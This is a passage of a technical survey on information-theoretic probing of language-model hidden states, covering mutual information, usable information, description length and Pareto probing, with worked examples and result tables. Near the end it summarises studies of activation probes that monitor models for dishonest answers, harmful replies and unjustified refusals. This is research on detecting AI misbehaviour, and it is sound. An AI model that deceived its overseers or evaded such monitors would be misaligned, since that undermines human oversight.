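The proof requires that different sentences never share vectors. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but a continuum of possible vectors, and even vectors drawn at random from a normal distribution would never coincide. But a network doesn't draw its vectors at random, and several of its operations, such as normalisation, can map different inputs to the same output. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) therefore treats transformers as not strictly invertible, but as invertible on the limited set of inputs they actually receive.

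Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, replaced the plausibility argument with a proof for transformers that read from left to right. ("Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs.) The proof considers the vector at the last token of a text:

1. For any two texts, the squared distance between their last vectors is a function of the network's weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane.
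2. It is not zero for all weights, because we can choose weights by hand that separate the two texts. For example, the last token can attend almost entirely to the first place where the texts differ.
3. Training starts from random weights, and the probability that they fall in a set with no volume is zero.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it cannot squash the region into a set with no volume. The probability is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

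A model with a finite vocabulary and context length can receive only finitely many texts, so the result holds for all pairs of texts at once. The exceptions require deliberate choices, such as giving two tokens identical embeddings. The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions.

Pimentel and colleagues' form of the assumption, that no two words in different sentences share a vector, is false for left-to-right models, because a token's vector depends only on the text up to and including that token. "Love" therefore has the same vector in "Love is blind", where it is a noun, and "Love your enemies", where it is a verb, so the vector can't contain the information that distinguishes them. Nikolaou and colleagues write that missing information is not the reason probes fail. This is true of the last vector or the full set of vectors, but not of an earlier vector alone.

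### Rounding and near-collisions

Pimentel and colleagues say in a footnote that they ignore the limited precision with which computers store numbers. Because of that limit, a vector with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more texts of 3,900 tokens than that, so some of them must share a last vector. But nearly all of these texts are gibberish, so this doesn't show that any two real texts share one.

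Researchers have looked for such collisions without finding any at normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of texts from Wikipedia, the web and computer code. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two last vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the final layer. They also took the ten texts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs. They again found no collisions.

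von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, tested what happens when the vectors themselves are less precise. Rounding each entry to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in deeper layers. von Strauss also proved a safety condition. If the closest two vectors are a distance m apart and have d entries, rounding cannot merge them as long as the gap between neighbouring values is smaller than m/√d. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but this doesn't contradict the 1,713 collisions. Rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, whose vectors can still have many more possible values.

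Vectors can also be distinct but almost identical. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* that certain different inputs can have final-token vectors that are arbitrarily close together. Low-precision arithmetic makes this worse, and the model then can't respond differently to the two inputs, so it makes errors in counting and copying. Yet the inputs count as perfectly distinguishable under mutual information if their vectors differ at all, even in the fortieth decimal place.

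Nikolaou and colleagues recovered texts from their vectors. Their algorithm runs the language model on possible first tokens until the result matches the observed vector, then does the same for the next token. It recovered every token of 100 texts from GPT-2 Small's vectors, taking 28 seconds on average for a text of 20 tokens. The vectors therefore contained the information, but the decoder needed all of them and a copy of the language model to recover it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) similarly argues that the vectors have only one correct inverse and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

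### Control functions and gain

Because the total amount of information says so little about a model, Pimentel and colleagues compare the vectors with a deliberately impoverished version. A control function c takes a vector and returns something that may contain less information. Theirs identifies the word and returns a static embedding for it, which removes the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

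gain = I(Y; h) − I(Y; c(h)) = H(Y | c(h)) − H(Y | h).

By the same decomposition as before, the gain equals I(Y; h | c(h)), so it can't be negative.

With perfect probes, the gain would also be a property of the language. Suppose 90% of words have only one possible tag, and each of the other 10% is equally likely to be a noun or a verb until we see the sentence. Context then adds an average of 0.1 bits per word. If the control keeps the word's identity, every model whose vectors identify the sentence, trained or untrained, has a gain of 0.1 bits.

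Real probes are imperfect, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes, chose the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data, and measured its cross-entropy on test data. They used two kinds of static vector as controls: fastText embeddings, which are trained on text in the language concerned, and one-hot codes, which only identify the word. The table gives the results in bits.

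| Language | Entropy of part-of-speech tags | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Left with one-hot codes | Gain over fastText, part of speech | Gain over fastText, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
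| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.57 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.93 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

In English, BERT reduces the uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.23, and fastText reduces it to 0.39. Even a flawless probe could therefore have gained only 0.39 bits over fastText. BERT leaves less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the word alone supplies most of the information, so part-of-speech tagging is not a very informative test of vectors that depend on context.

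Dependency labels, such as subject and object, depend more on context. "Love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love". BERT beats fastText in every language on this task, with the largest gain in English. Pimentel and colleagues describe the gain as at most 12% more information than the control, but the 12% is a share of the labels' total entropy (0.55 out of 4.48 bits). Whether the gain looks small depends on what it is compared with. It is 16% of the 3.48 bits that fastText provides, and more than half of the 1.00 bit of uncertainty that fastText leaves.

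### Why some gains are negative

A true gain can't be negative, but six of the estimates for part of speech are. Each estimate subtracts one probe's cross-entropy from another's, and each cross-entropy is too high by that probe's divergence from the true probabilities. So

estimated gain = true gain − KL(BERT probe) + KL(control probe).

If the BERT probe fits its data worse than the control probe, the error can outweigh the true gain. A perfect BERT probe could identify the word, look up its fastText embedding and do at least as well as the control. With limited training data, a real probe may not learn to do this. The true gain is also probably small in several of these languages. Pimentel and colleagues roughly estimate that knowing the word leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty in Turkish and 0.06 in Finnish, compared with 0.26 in English. These estimates tend to be too low, because many words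 are too rare for their ambiguity to show.

The one-hot codes show the same problem. A one-hot code identifies the word exactly, so in theory it contains at least as much information as a fastText embedding. Yet the estimated uncertainty is lower with fastText in all eleven languages (in Basque, for example, it is 0.29 bits against 0.80). A probe can only guess when given the one-hot code of a word that wasn't in its training data, whereas fastText gives similar words similar embeddings. The estimates therefore reflect both how much information the vectors contain and how easily a probe can learn from them.

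### Changing the labels or changing the vectors

A control task randomises the labels, while a control function degrades the vectors. To prove that the two have similar errors, Zhu and Rudzicz subtract the probe's cross-entropy on the real task from its cross-entropy on the control. By their equation, the difference in either case is

I(Y; h) − KL(real task) + KL(control) + a constant.

Their proof assumes ideal randomisation, in which either the control labels are independent of the vectors or the control vectors are independent of the labels. The probe can then learn nothing from the control except how common each label is.

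In the original papers, however, both Hewitt and Liang's random labels and Pimentel and colleagues' fastText embeddings depend on the word. The control task requires the probe to memorise arbitrary labels, while the control function requires it to predict real tags from words. A small probe may be bad at memorising but good at predicting tags, so KL(control) can differ greatly between the two methods. This may help explain why Zhu and Rudzicz found only weak correlations between the two criteria in practice.

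Across more than 10,000 settings in their experiments, smaller probes generally did better on both criteria. This is less surprising given that a probe can raise its estimated gain by doing badly on the control. Pimentel and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the two probes separately, each to minimize its own cross-entropy.

### The premise that critics reject

The derivation of the bound is sound, but critics reject the second step, which treats mutual information as the measure of how informative a representation is. This assumes a reader with unlimited data and computing power, which neither a probe nor the model's later layers have. Alternatives such as usable information and Bayesian mutual information drop this assumption.

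A similar problem has since appeared in research that intervenes on models. Some researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm by swapping parts of its internal state and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This requires a map between the network's vectors and the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm for the task under certain assumptions, one of which is that different inputs get different vectors. In the paper's experiments, flexible maps reached 100% agreement even on language models with random weights. Sutter and colleagues, who include Pimentel, compare this to the dispute over complex probes, which they say "was never solved".

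Pimentel and colleagues had already recognised the problem in 2020. They accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract without adding information, and that simple probes may show whether later parts of a system could easily use the syntactic information. But they don't think the number of layers in a probe can measure ease of extraction, because an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. They ask researchers to stop arguing about probe size and define ease of extraction rigorously, though they don't attempt a definition themselves.

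## Ease of extraction

Two definitions of ease of extraction appeared in 2020. Usable information is the information a probe can extract when the functions it can compute are limited. Description length is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels, including the bits needed for the probe itself. Later measures depend on a prior over probes or on the number of labelled examples.

### Usable information

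Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a probe family V. Each probe f in the family takes a vector and returns a probability for every label. The V-entropy is the lowest average cross-entropy that the family can reach:

H_V(Y | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[h](Y)].

H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes that receive no vector. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

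I_V(h → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h).

The definition requires only that if some probe in the family can output a certain set of probabilities, the family also contains a probe that outputs them for every vector. Linear probes and MLPs meet this requirement, since we can set their weights to zero. Because a probe can always ignore the vector, usable information is never negative.

Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every function, and is proportional to R² if V contains only linear regressions with normally distributed error of fixed variance.

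In the coin-toss example, the vector contained 1 bit of information about whether a and b agreed, but a linear probe could use none of it. To see why, write each toss as 0 or 1 and let y = a XOR b, which is 1 when the tosses differ. A linear probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant c gives these scores:

| a | b | ab | y | Linear probe's score from (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c |
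| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | w₂ + c |

The probe should give low scores when y is 0 and high scores when y is 1. But the scores in each pair of rows add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so improving the score in one row makes scores elsewhere worse by the same amount. Cross-entropy rises more for a wrong score than it falls for an equally large right one, so the best linear probe scores 0 everywhere and assigns each label a probability of one half. The cross-entropy is then 1 bit per label, and the usable information is 0 bits.

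Adding ab as a third coordinate makes y a linear function of the coordinates, since y = a + b − 2ab. A linear probe with the score k(2a + 2b − 4ab − 1) then outputs k when y is 1 and −k when y is 0. With k = 5 the cross-entropy is about 0.01 bits, and it approaches 0 as k grows, so the usable information is 1 bit. Adding ab leaves the mutual information at 1 bit, because ab depends only on a and b.

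Processing can therefore create usable information, and Xu and colleagues give decryption as a practical example. An encrypted message contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, but a text classifier can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) denies any violation, since a feature such as ab only makes existing information easier to use. The dispute is about words, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds for it.

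Researchers also compute a pointwise version for single examples. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 1/4 with the vector and 1/2 without it, the pointwise value is −1 bit. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that a negative value means the prediction would have been better without the input.

Xu and colleagues prove that a researcher can estimate usable information from a sample. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, an estimate from N examples is wrong by at most

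4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N),

where R measures how well the family can fit random noise and B limits the size of the log-probabilities. The guarantee is weak at the sizes common in probing. With 10,000 examples, probabilities no lower than 0.7% and 90% confidence, the second term alone is about 0.35 bits. Actual errors are probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show that.

The theory also doesn't specify which family of probes to use. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) says that researchers should choose it for reasons outside the theory. The measure holds the family fixed and assumes enough data to find the best probe in it, so two representations can have the same usable information even if a probe needs 100 examples to learn from one and 100,000 to learn from the other.

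### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as static word embeddings, by subtracting one probe's score from the other's. This can give a strange result when the layer and the baseline contain different information.

In the earlier example, one word in ten could equally well be a noun or a verb. If half of all the words are nouns and half are verbs, the word alone supplies 0.9 of the 1 bit of information about the tag. Suppose a layer has a single coordinate, which is +1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for an ambiguous word used as a verb, and 0 for all other words. A probe on this layer obtains exactly the 0.1 bits that the word-only baseline lacks, but subtracting the baseline gives −0.8.

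Conditional probing gives both probes the baseline B. One receives B and the layer's vector h, while the other receives B and a vector of zeros. The difference between them estimates

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h).

In the example, the word and the layer together provide the full bit, so the layer adds 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 bits. In theory, the conditional value can't be negative, because the probe can ignore h. The gain that Pimentel and colleagues estimated can be negative, because their BERT probe had to recover the word from BERT's vector before it could match the control.

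Hewitt and colleagues applied linear probes to ELMo, with its word embeddings as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Layer 1 minus baseline | Layer 2 minus baseline | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech, finer tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
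| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02 or 0.01. Much of that lead therefore reflected information already available in the word embeddings, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. The remaining lead may not mean much, because estimation or rounding errors are about as large. A conditional value should never be lower than the plain difference, but for sentiment in layer 1 it is 0.01 bits lower.

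Hewitt and colleagues found a similar pattern in the twelve layers of RoBERTa-base. Plain subtraction shows information about part of speech fading in the later layers, but conditional probing shows that the part the embeddings don't supply persists into much deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the trends for named entities and sentiment.

A conditional value can also depend on the combination of a layer and its baseline. In the XOR example, if the baseline is a and the layer contains only b, the layer adds 1 bit with an MLP probe, although b alone gives no information about y.

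### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, include the effort of learning in a probe's score. They imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives a label the probability p, Alice can send that label in −log₂ p bits, so the number of bits for all the labels is the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to send it. Voita and Titov account for these bits in two ways.

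The variational code pays for the weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α for the weights, and Alice describes the trained weights by a distribution β, which is narrow for a weight that needs a precise value and wide for one that doesn't. The total is

KL(β ‖ α) + the average of −Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) over weights θ drawn from β.

For example, suppose a weight's prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sending a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 increases this to 6.6 bits. Training minimises the total bits for the weights and labels, so a weight remains precise only if the precision saves more bits on the labels than it adds for the weight.

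In the online code, Alice sends the first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train the same probe on those labels, starting from the same random seed, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain after each block until Bob has all the labels. Because Bob trains the probe himself, Alice never sends its weights. The table shows 1,000 binary labels sent this way for two representations, A and B.

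| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels in the block | 100 | 100 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Labels Bob already has | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | |
| A, bits per label | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 360 bits |
| B, bits per label | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 470 bits |

The final probes are equally good, at 0.2 bits per label, but a probe learns faster from A, so the labels take 110 fewer bits to send with A than with B. If Bob had the final probe from the start, all the labels would take 200 bits in either case. Voita and Titov treat the excess over 200 bits as the length of the probe's description, which is 160 bits for A and 270 for B.

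The block sizes affect the result. If Alice sent the first 400 labels as one block, both representations would need 400 + 120 = 520 bits and the difference would disappear. Voita and Titov used eleven steps, starting with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling each time.

### Control tasks and random networks

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Code lengths are in kilobits and cover about 950,000 labels.

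| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real task | Variational code, control | Online code, real task | Online code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real ones, but the random labels need a longer code. With the variational code, the random labels also required a larger probe on layer 1, where training left 272 and 260 active inputs in the probe's two hidden layers, compared with 55 and 35 for the real labels.

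Voita and Titov say that code length gives the correct result for the word embeddings and accuracy gives the wrong one, but part of this success is guaranteed. Nothing in the vectors can predict the random label of a word that Bob hasn't seen, so the label of each new word takes several bits to send on average, whatever representation Alice uses. Real tags are more regular, so they take fewer bits. The difference between the two code lengths therefore reflects the labels as well as the vectors.

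Code length was more stable than accuracy across random seeds. Layer 1 had a shorter code than layer 2 with all five seeds, but its accuracy was higher with one seed (97.48% versus 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% versus 97.48%).

They also compared ELMo with a version that kept the trained word embeddings but had random weights in the layers above them. The table shows the results for the first layer, with accuracies converted to error rates.

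| Task | Errors, trained | Errors, random | Ratio | Online code, trained | Online code, random | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 2.2% | 4.3% | 2.0 | 192 | 294 | 1.5 |
| Constituents | 13.6% | 22.4% | 1.6 | 570 | 1,081 | 1.9 |
| Dependency labels | 6.0% | 9.7% | 1.6 | 74 | 106 | 1.4 |
| Named entities | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.3 | 27 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Semantic roles | 8.1% | 15.6% | 1.9 | 212 | 365 | 1.7 |
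| Coreference | 7.1% | 9.3% | 1.3 | 51 | 65 | 1.3 |
| Semantic relations | 24.8% | 30.9% | 1.2 | 8.8 | 11.8 | 1.3 |

Voita and Titov argue that accuracy fails to separate trained from random networks. But with accuracies of 97.8% for the trained network and 95.7% for the random one, the probe makes about twice as many errors on the random network. In most of these tasks, the error rates differ by as large a factor as the code lengths. Description length therefore has a clearer advantage over accuracy for control tasks than for random networks.

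The two codes usually agree, except on coreference (deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing). For the second layer, the variational code is shorter with random weights than with trained ones (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the online code is longer with random weights (65 against 55).

### Information relative to a prior

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, combine a probe family with a prior over its weights and a dataset of N examples. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which gives the probe's predictions. Bayesian mutual information is the resulting reduction in cross-entropy:

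I(h → Y | N examples) = H(Y | N examples) − H(Y | h, N examples).

Both terms on the right measure how well the predictions fit the true distribution. The first uses predictions made without the vector. In the example with 1,000 labels, the value for A is 0.4 bits after 100 labels, 0.6 after 200 and 0.8 after 400. For B, the values at those points are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 bits. Description length adds up the prediction losses along the whole learning curve, while Bayesian mutual information gives the height of the curve at a chosen point. With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to usable information under certain conditions, and to mutual information if the family also contains the true distribution.

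Bayesian mutual information can be negative, unlike usable information. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but the prior gives a match a probability of 2/3. Predicting one coin from the other then has an average loss of 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit when the other coin is ignored, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell found negative values in practice too. They trained probes with up to two hidden layers on four languages, with datasets ranging from a single example to a whole treebank. With very little data, probes using vectors from BERT and similar models predicted dependency labels worse than label frequencies alone did. Probes using static fastText embeddings did not have this problem. Pimentel and Cotterell attribute the result to overfitting, since their prior was weak and the vectors had many dimensions. They also approximated the posterior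 by a single best set of weights. Averaging over many sets would normally give less confident predictions, so a different approximation might have made the results less poor.

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) scores a representation by its model evidence, which is the probability that a probe assigns to all the labels when we average over the prior:

p(labels | vectors, P) = ∫ p(labels | vectors, θ) p(θ | P) dθ.

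P specifies the probe's architecture and prior. The representation's score is the highest evidence that any P in a chosen set can give.

Suppose a probe predicts a binary label from the sign of one coordinate and is right with an unknown probability r. If the prior for r is uniform, the evidence for four correct predictions in a row is ∫ r⁴ dr = 1/5, compared with 1/16 for guessing. The evidence is also the product of the probabilities that each prediction is right given that the earlier ones were, 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5. Its negative logarithm, here 2.3 bits, is therefore the length of an online code that sends one label per block and averages over all possible weights. The variational code is always at least this long.

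The code length also depends on the prior. A prior with density 2r, which favours accurate probes, raises the evidence to 1/3 and shortens the code to 1.6 bits. After 1,000 correct predictions, the codes under the two priors are 10.0 and 9.0 bits, so the difference per label is almost zero. But real probes may have a million weights, and in the variational example, widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 lengthens the code for a single weight from 3.3 to 5.9 bits.

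*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* reduces this problem by comparing many architectures and priors. It found that different representations do best with different probes, so a comparison based on one fixed probe can be misleading. But the method measures a representation's bias towards a task with a single number. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) objects that such a number can't be used to test explanations of what produces the bias.

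### How many examples are enough?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to choose the size of a dataset for comparing two representations or two probes. The researcher runs a small pilot study, halves the difference between the two accuracies, and finds the number of training examples n for which a bound on the error is that small:

error ≤ √(2 ln(2F/δ) / n),

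where F is the number of possible probes and δ, which they set to 10⁻⁸, is the chance that the bound fails. For vectors with 4,096 entries, they calculate that an error of 0.05 requires about 40,000 examples. This would suit a pilot difference of ten percentage points. A difference of two points would need 25 times as many, or about a million.

However, the calculation counts far too few probes. Each of the 4,097 weights can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible probes, but Zhu and colleagues count only 2³² × 4,097. With the correct count, an error of 0.05 requires about 73 million examples, so the bound guarantees nothing at the dataset sizes they recommend. Their case studies still give the method some support as a rule of thumb, because in simulations the recommended datasets had more than an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

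Probes that monitor language models often have to work with much less data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied cases where examples of the behaviour to be detected (positives) are scarce but ordinary examples (negatives) are plentiful. They trained probes to detect spam from Gemma 2 9B's vectors and dishonest answers from Llama 3.3 70B's, using a few positives and either the same number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). The table shows the average improvement from using many negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall is the share of positives that a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

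| Task | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The extra negatives helped most when positive examples were very scarce. They helped less when the researchers tested the email probes on text messages. With 1–10 positive examples, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031.

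Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write additional positive examples. Doubling the positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling them with real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse. They warn that spam is an easy concept and that the results may not carry over to complex misbehaviour.

Checkervarty (2026) asked why some probes need more examples than others in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*. He trained linear probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instruction. He then tested them on 14 collections of conversations, each of a different kind, and measured how many examples produced half of the eventual improvement. The table gives medians for Gemma 3 27B. In the last two columns, each synthetic example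 names the kind of conversation it represents.

| Concept | Examples for half the gain, all settings | Examples for half the gain, same kind only | AUROC on the other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 22 | 7 | 0.98 |
| Harmful reply | 22 | 7 | 0.86 |
| Follows the instruction | 164 | 11 | 0.80 |

A probe learns to classify any one kind of instruction-following conversation from about 11 examples. Learning the whole concept takes many more, because a probe trained on one kind works less well on others. For instance, a probe trained to detect unjustified refusals is worse at detecting answers that contradict a document. Checkervarty attributes 79% of the difference in data needs (on a logarithmic scale) to this lack of transfer, and 66% with real conversations.

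The result covers only three concepts, and the estimated number of examples is uncertain by more than a factor of ten for a third of the fitted curves. But it complicates every measure based on a learning curve, because a long code may mean either that a property is hard to read from the vectors or that the label covers several properties that are each easy to read.

### Does this settle the choice of probe?

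All of these measures still require choosing a probe family. A linear family would need about 1,000 bits to encode 1,000 XOR labels, because its best probe does no better than guessing. An MLP could learn the rule from the first few hundred labels and encode the rest with almost no additional bits. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), which describes how to implement description-length probes, makes this dependence explicit by defining the ideal code length relative to a class of models.

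Voita and Titov present description length as a way to avoid searching for the right probe settings. They tested ten settings on the control task, and the real labels had a shorter code than the control labels in all ten. In eight of them, accuracy on the word embeddings was higher for the control labels. But all ten probes were MLPs, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. The experiment therefore shows that the size of an MLP matters little for this comparison, but it doesn't test whether a linear probe would give the same result.

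The amount of data can change the ranking too. Suppose a third representation, C, needs 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 bits per label in the four blocks. Its code is 440 bits long, which is shorter than B's 470. If C then continues to need 0.3 bits per label and B 0.2, the codes are equally long after another 300 labels, and B's is shorter from then on. Pimentel and Cotterell object to description length because it grows without limit as the dataset grows. Dividing by the number of labels would fix this, but the ranking would still depend on how many labels the researcher used. Bayesian mutual information has the same problem, since C is ahead after 200 labels and B is ahead after 400.

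For part of speech in ELMo, description length favours the first layer, Hewitt and Liang's selectivity favours the second, and conditional probing finds almost no difference. These results are compatible. Selectivity is higher for the second layer because word identity is harder to read from it, whereas conditional probing supplies the word to both probes. Which layer is "better" at part of speech therefore depends on which comparison is relevant to the researcher's question.

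Still, choosing a family, prior or data schedule openly is an improvement, because other researchers can then change it and see whether the result holds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach from probes to further training of the language model itself. It defines a model's "reachability" as the best expected score that a stated set of training procedures can achieve within a stated budget. Two versions of OLMo-2 both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems, so they would have looked identical with a budget of zero, but after the same training their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%.

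For ordinary probes, publishing full learning curves for several families would let readers see the amount of training data at which the ranking of two representations reverses. Readers could also see whether a linear probe lags behind an MLP because it needs more data or because it can't represent the property at all.

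## Reporting accuracy against complexity

A learning curve shows how a probe's score changes with the amount of data. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar curve for the probe's complexity. The researcher trains many probes, from very simple to very flexible, plots each one's accuracy against its complexity, and compares representations by their curves.

*Pareto Probing* argues that choosing a probe by accuracy alone or by simplicity alone is uninformative. Pimentel's earlier paper favoured the most accurate probe, but it also proved that a perfect probe gives the same score to all vectors that identify the sentence. *Pareto Probing* therefore concludes that someone who only wants the highest accuracy is doing ordinary research on part-of-speech tagging, and learns about sentences rather than vectors.

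The simplest probes have a different problem, because they can use little more than a word's identity, which is easiest to read from a one-hot code. When Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by the nuclear norm (explained below), the simplest probes were most accurate on one-hot codes. If we compared representations using only the simplest probes, one-hot codes would appear to contain more syntax than BERT's vectors.

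### The frontier and its area

One probe dominates another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and strictly better in at least one of the two. The Pareto frontier is the set of probes that no other probe dominates. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 and accuracies of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.75. The second dominates the third, so the frontier consists of the first two.

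The Pareto hypervolume is the area under the frontier. If complexity can't exceed 1, the calculation for this example has three parts:

- For budgets below 0.2, no probe is simple enough, so the area is 0.
- From 0.2 to 0.6, the best accuracy is 0.6, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.
- From 0.6 to 1, the best accuracy is 0.8, which adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

The total is 0.56, which is also the average of the best accuracy over all budgets from 0 to 1.

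Different frontiers can have the same area. A second representation with a single probe at complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.7 also has an area of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, although it is better for small complexity budgets and worse for large ones. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the curves along with the areas.

Which representation scores higher can also depend on the complexity limit. If we raise the limit to 2 and divide the areas by 2, the first representation leads 0.68 to 0.63. With a limit of 0.6, the second leads 0.47 to 0.40. Some measures of complexity have no natural maximum, so the researcher has to choose a limit.

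### Measures of complexity

A linear probe's weight matrix W can be broken down into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Suppose W's only nonzero singular values are 3 and 1.

| Measure | In the example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rank: the number of nonzero singular values, up to a limit that the researcher sets | 2 | The capacity of a family, since no probe in it can use more directions |
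| Nuclear norm: the sum of the singular values, which training penalises | 4 | A bias in training towards small matrices, and the size of one trained probe |
| Memorisation: the training accuracy of the same kind of probe after the researcher shuffles the labels | Requires an experiment | The capacity of a family, under particular training settings, to fit arbitrary labels |

Rank is easy to interpret but often too coarse. For a yes-or-no property, the weight matrix W has a single row, so every nonzero linear probe has rank 1. The nuclear norm is then the length of the weight vector.

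The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the vectors. If we double every vector and halve W, the predictions stay the same but the norm halves. A comparison between BERT and fastText can therefore reflect the lengths of their vectors. Pimentel and colleagues also trained the one-hot codes together with the probe, while keeping all other vectors fixed. Training could lengthen the codes or move part of the task into them, and the norm of W would not measure either change.

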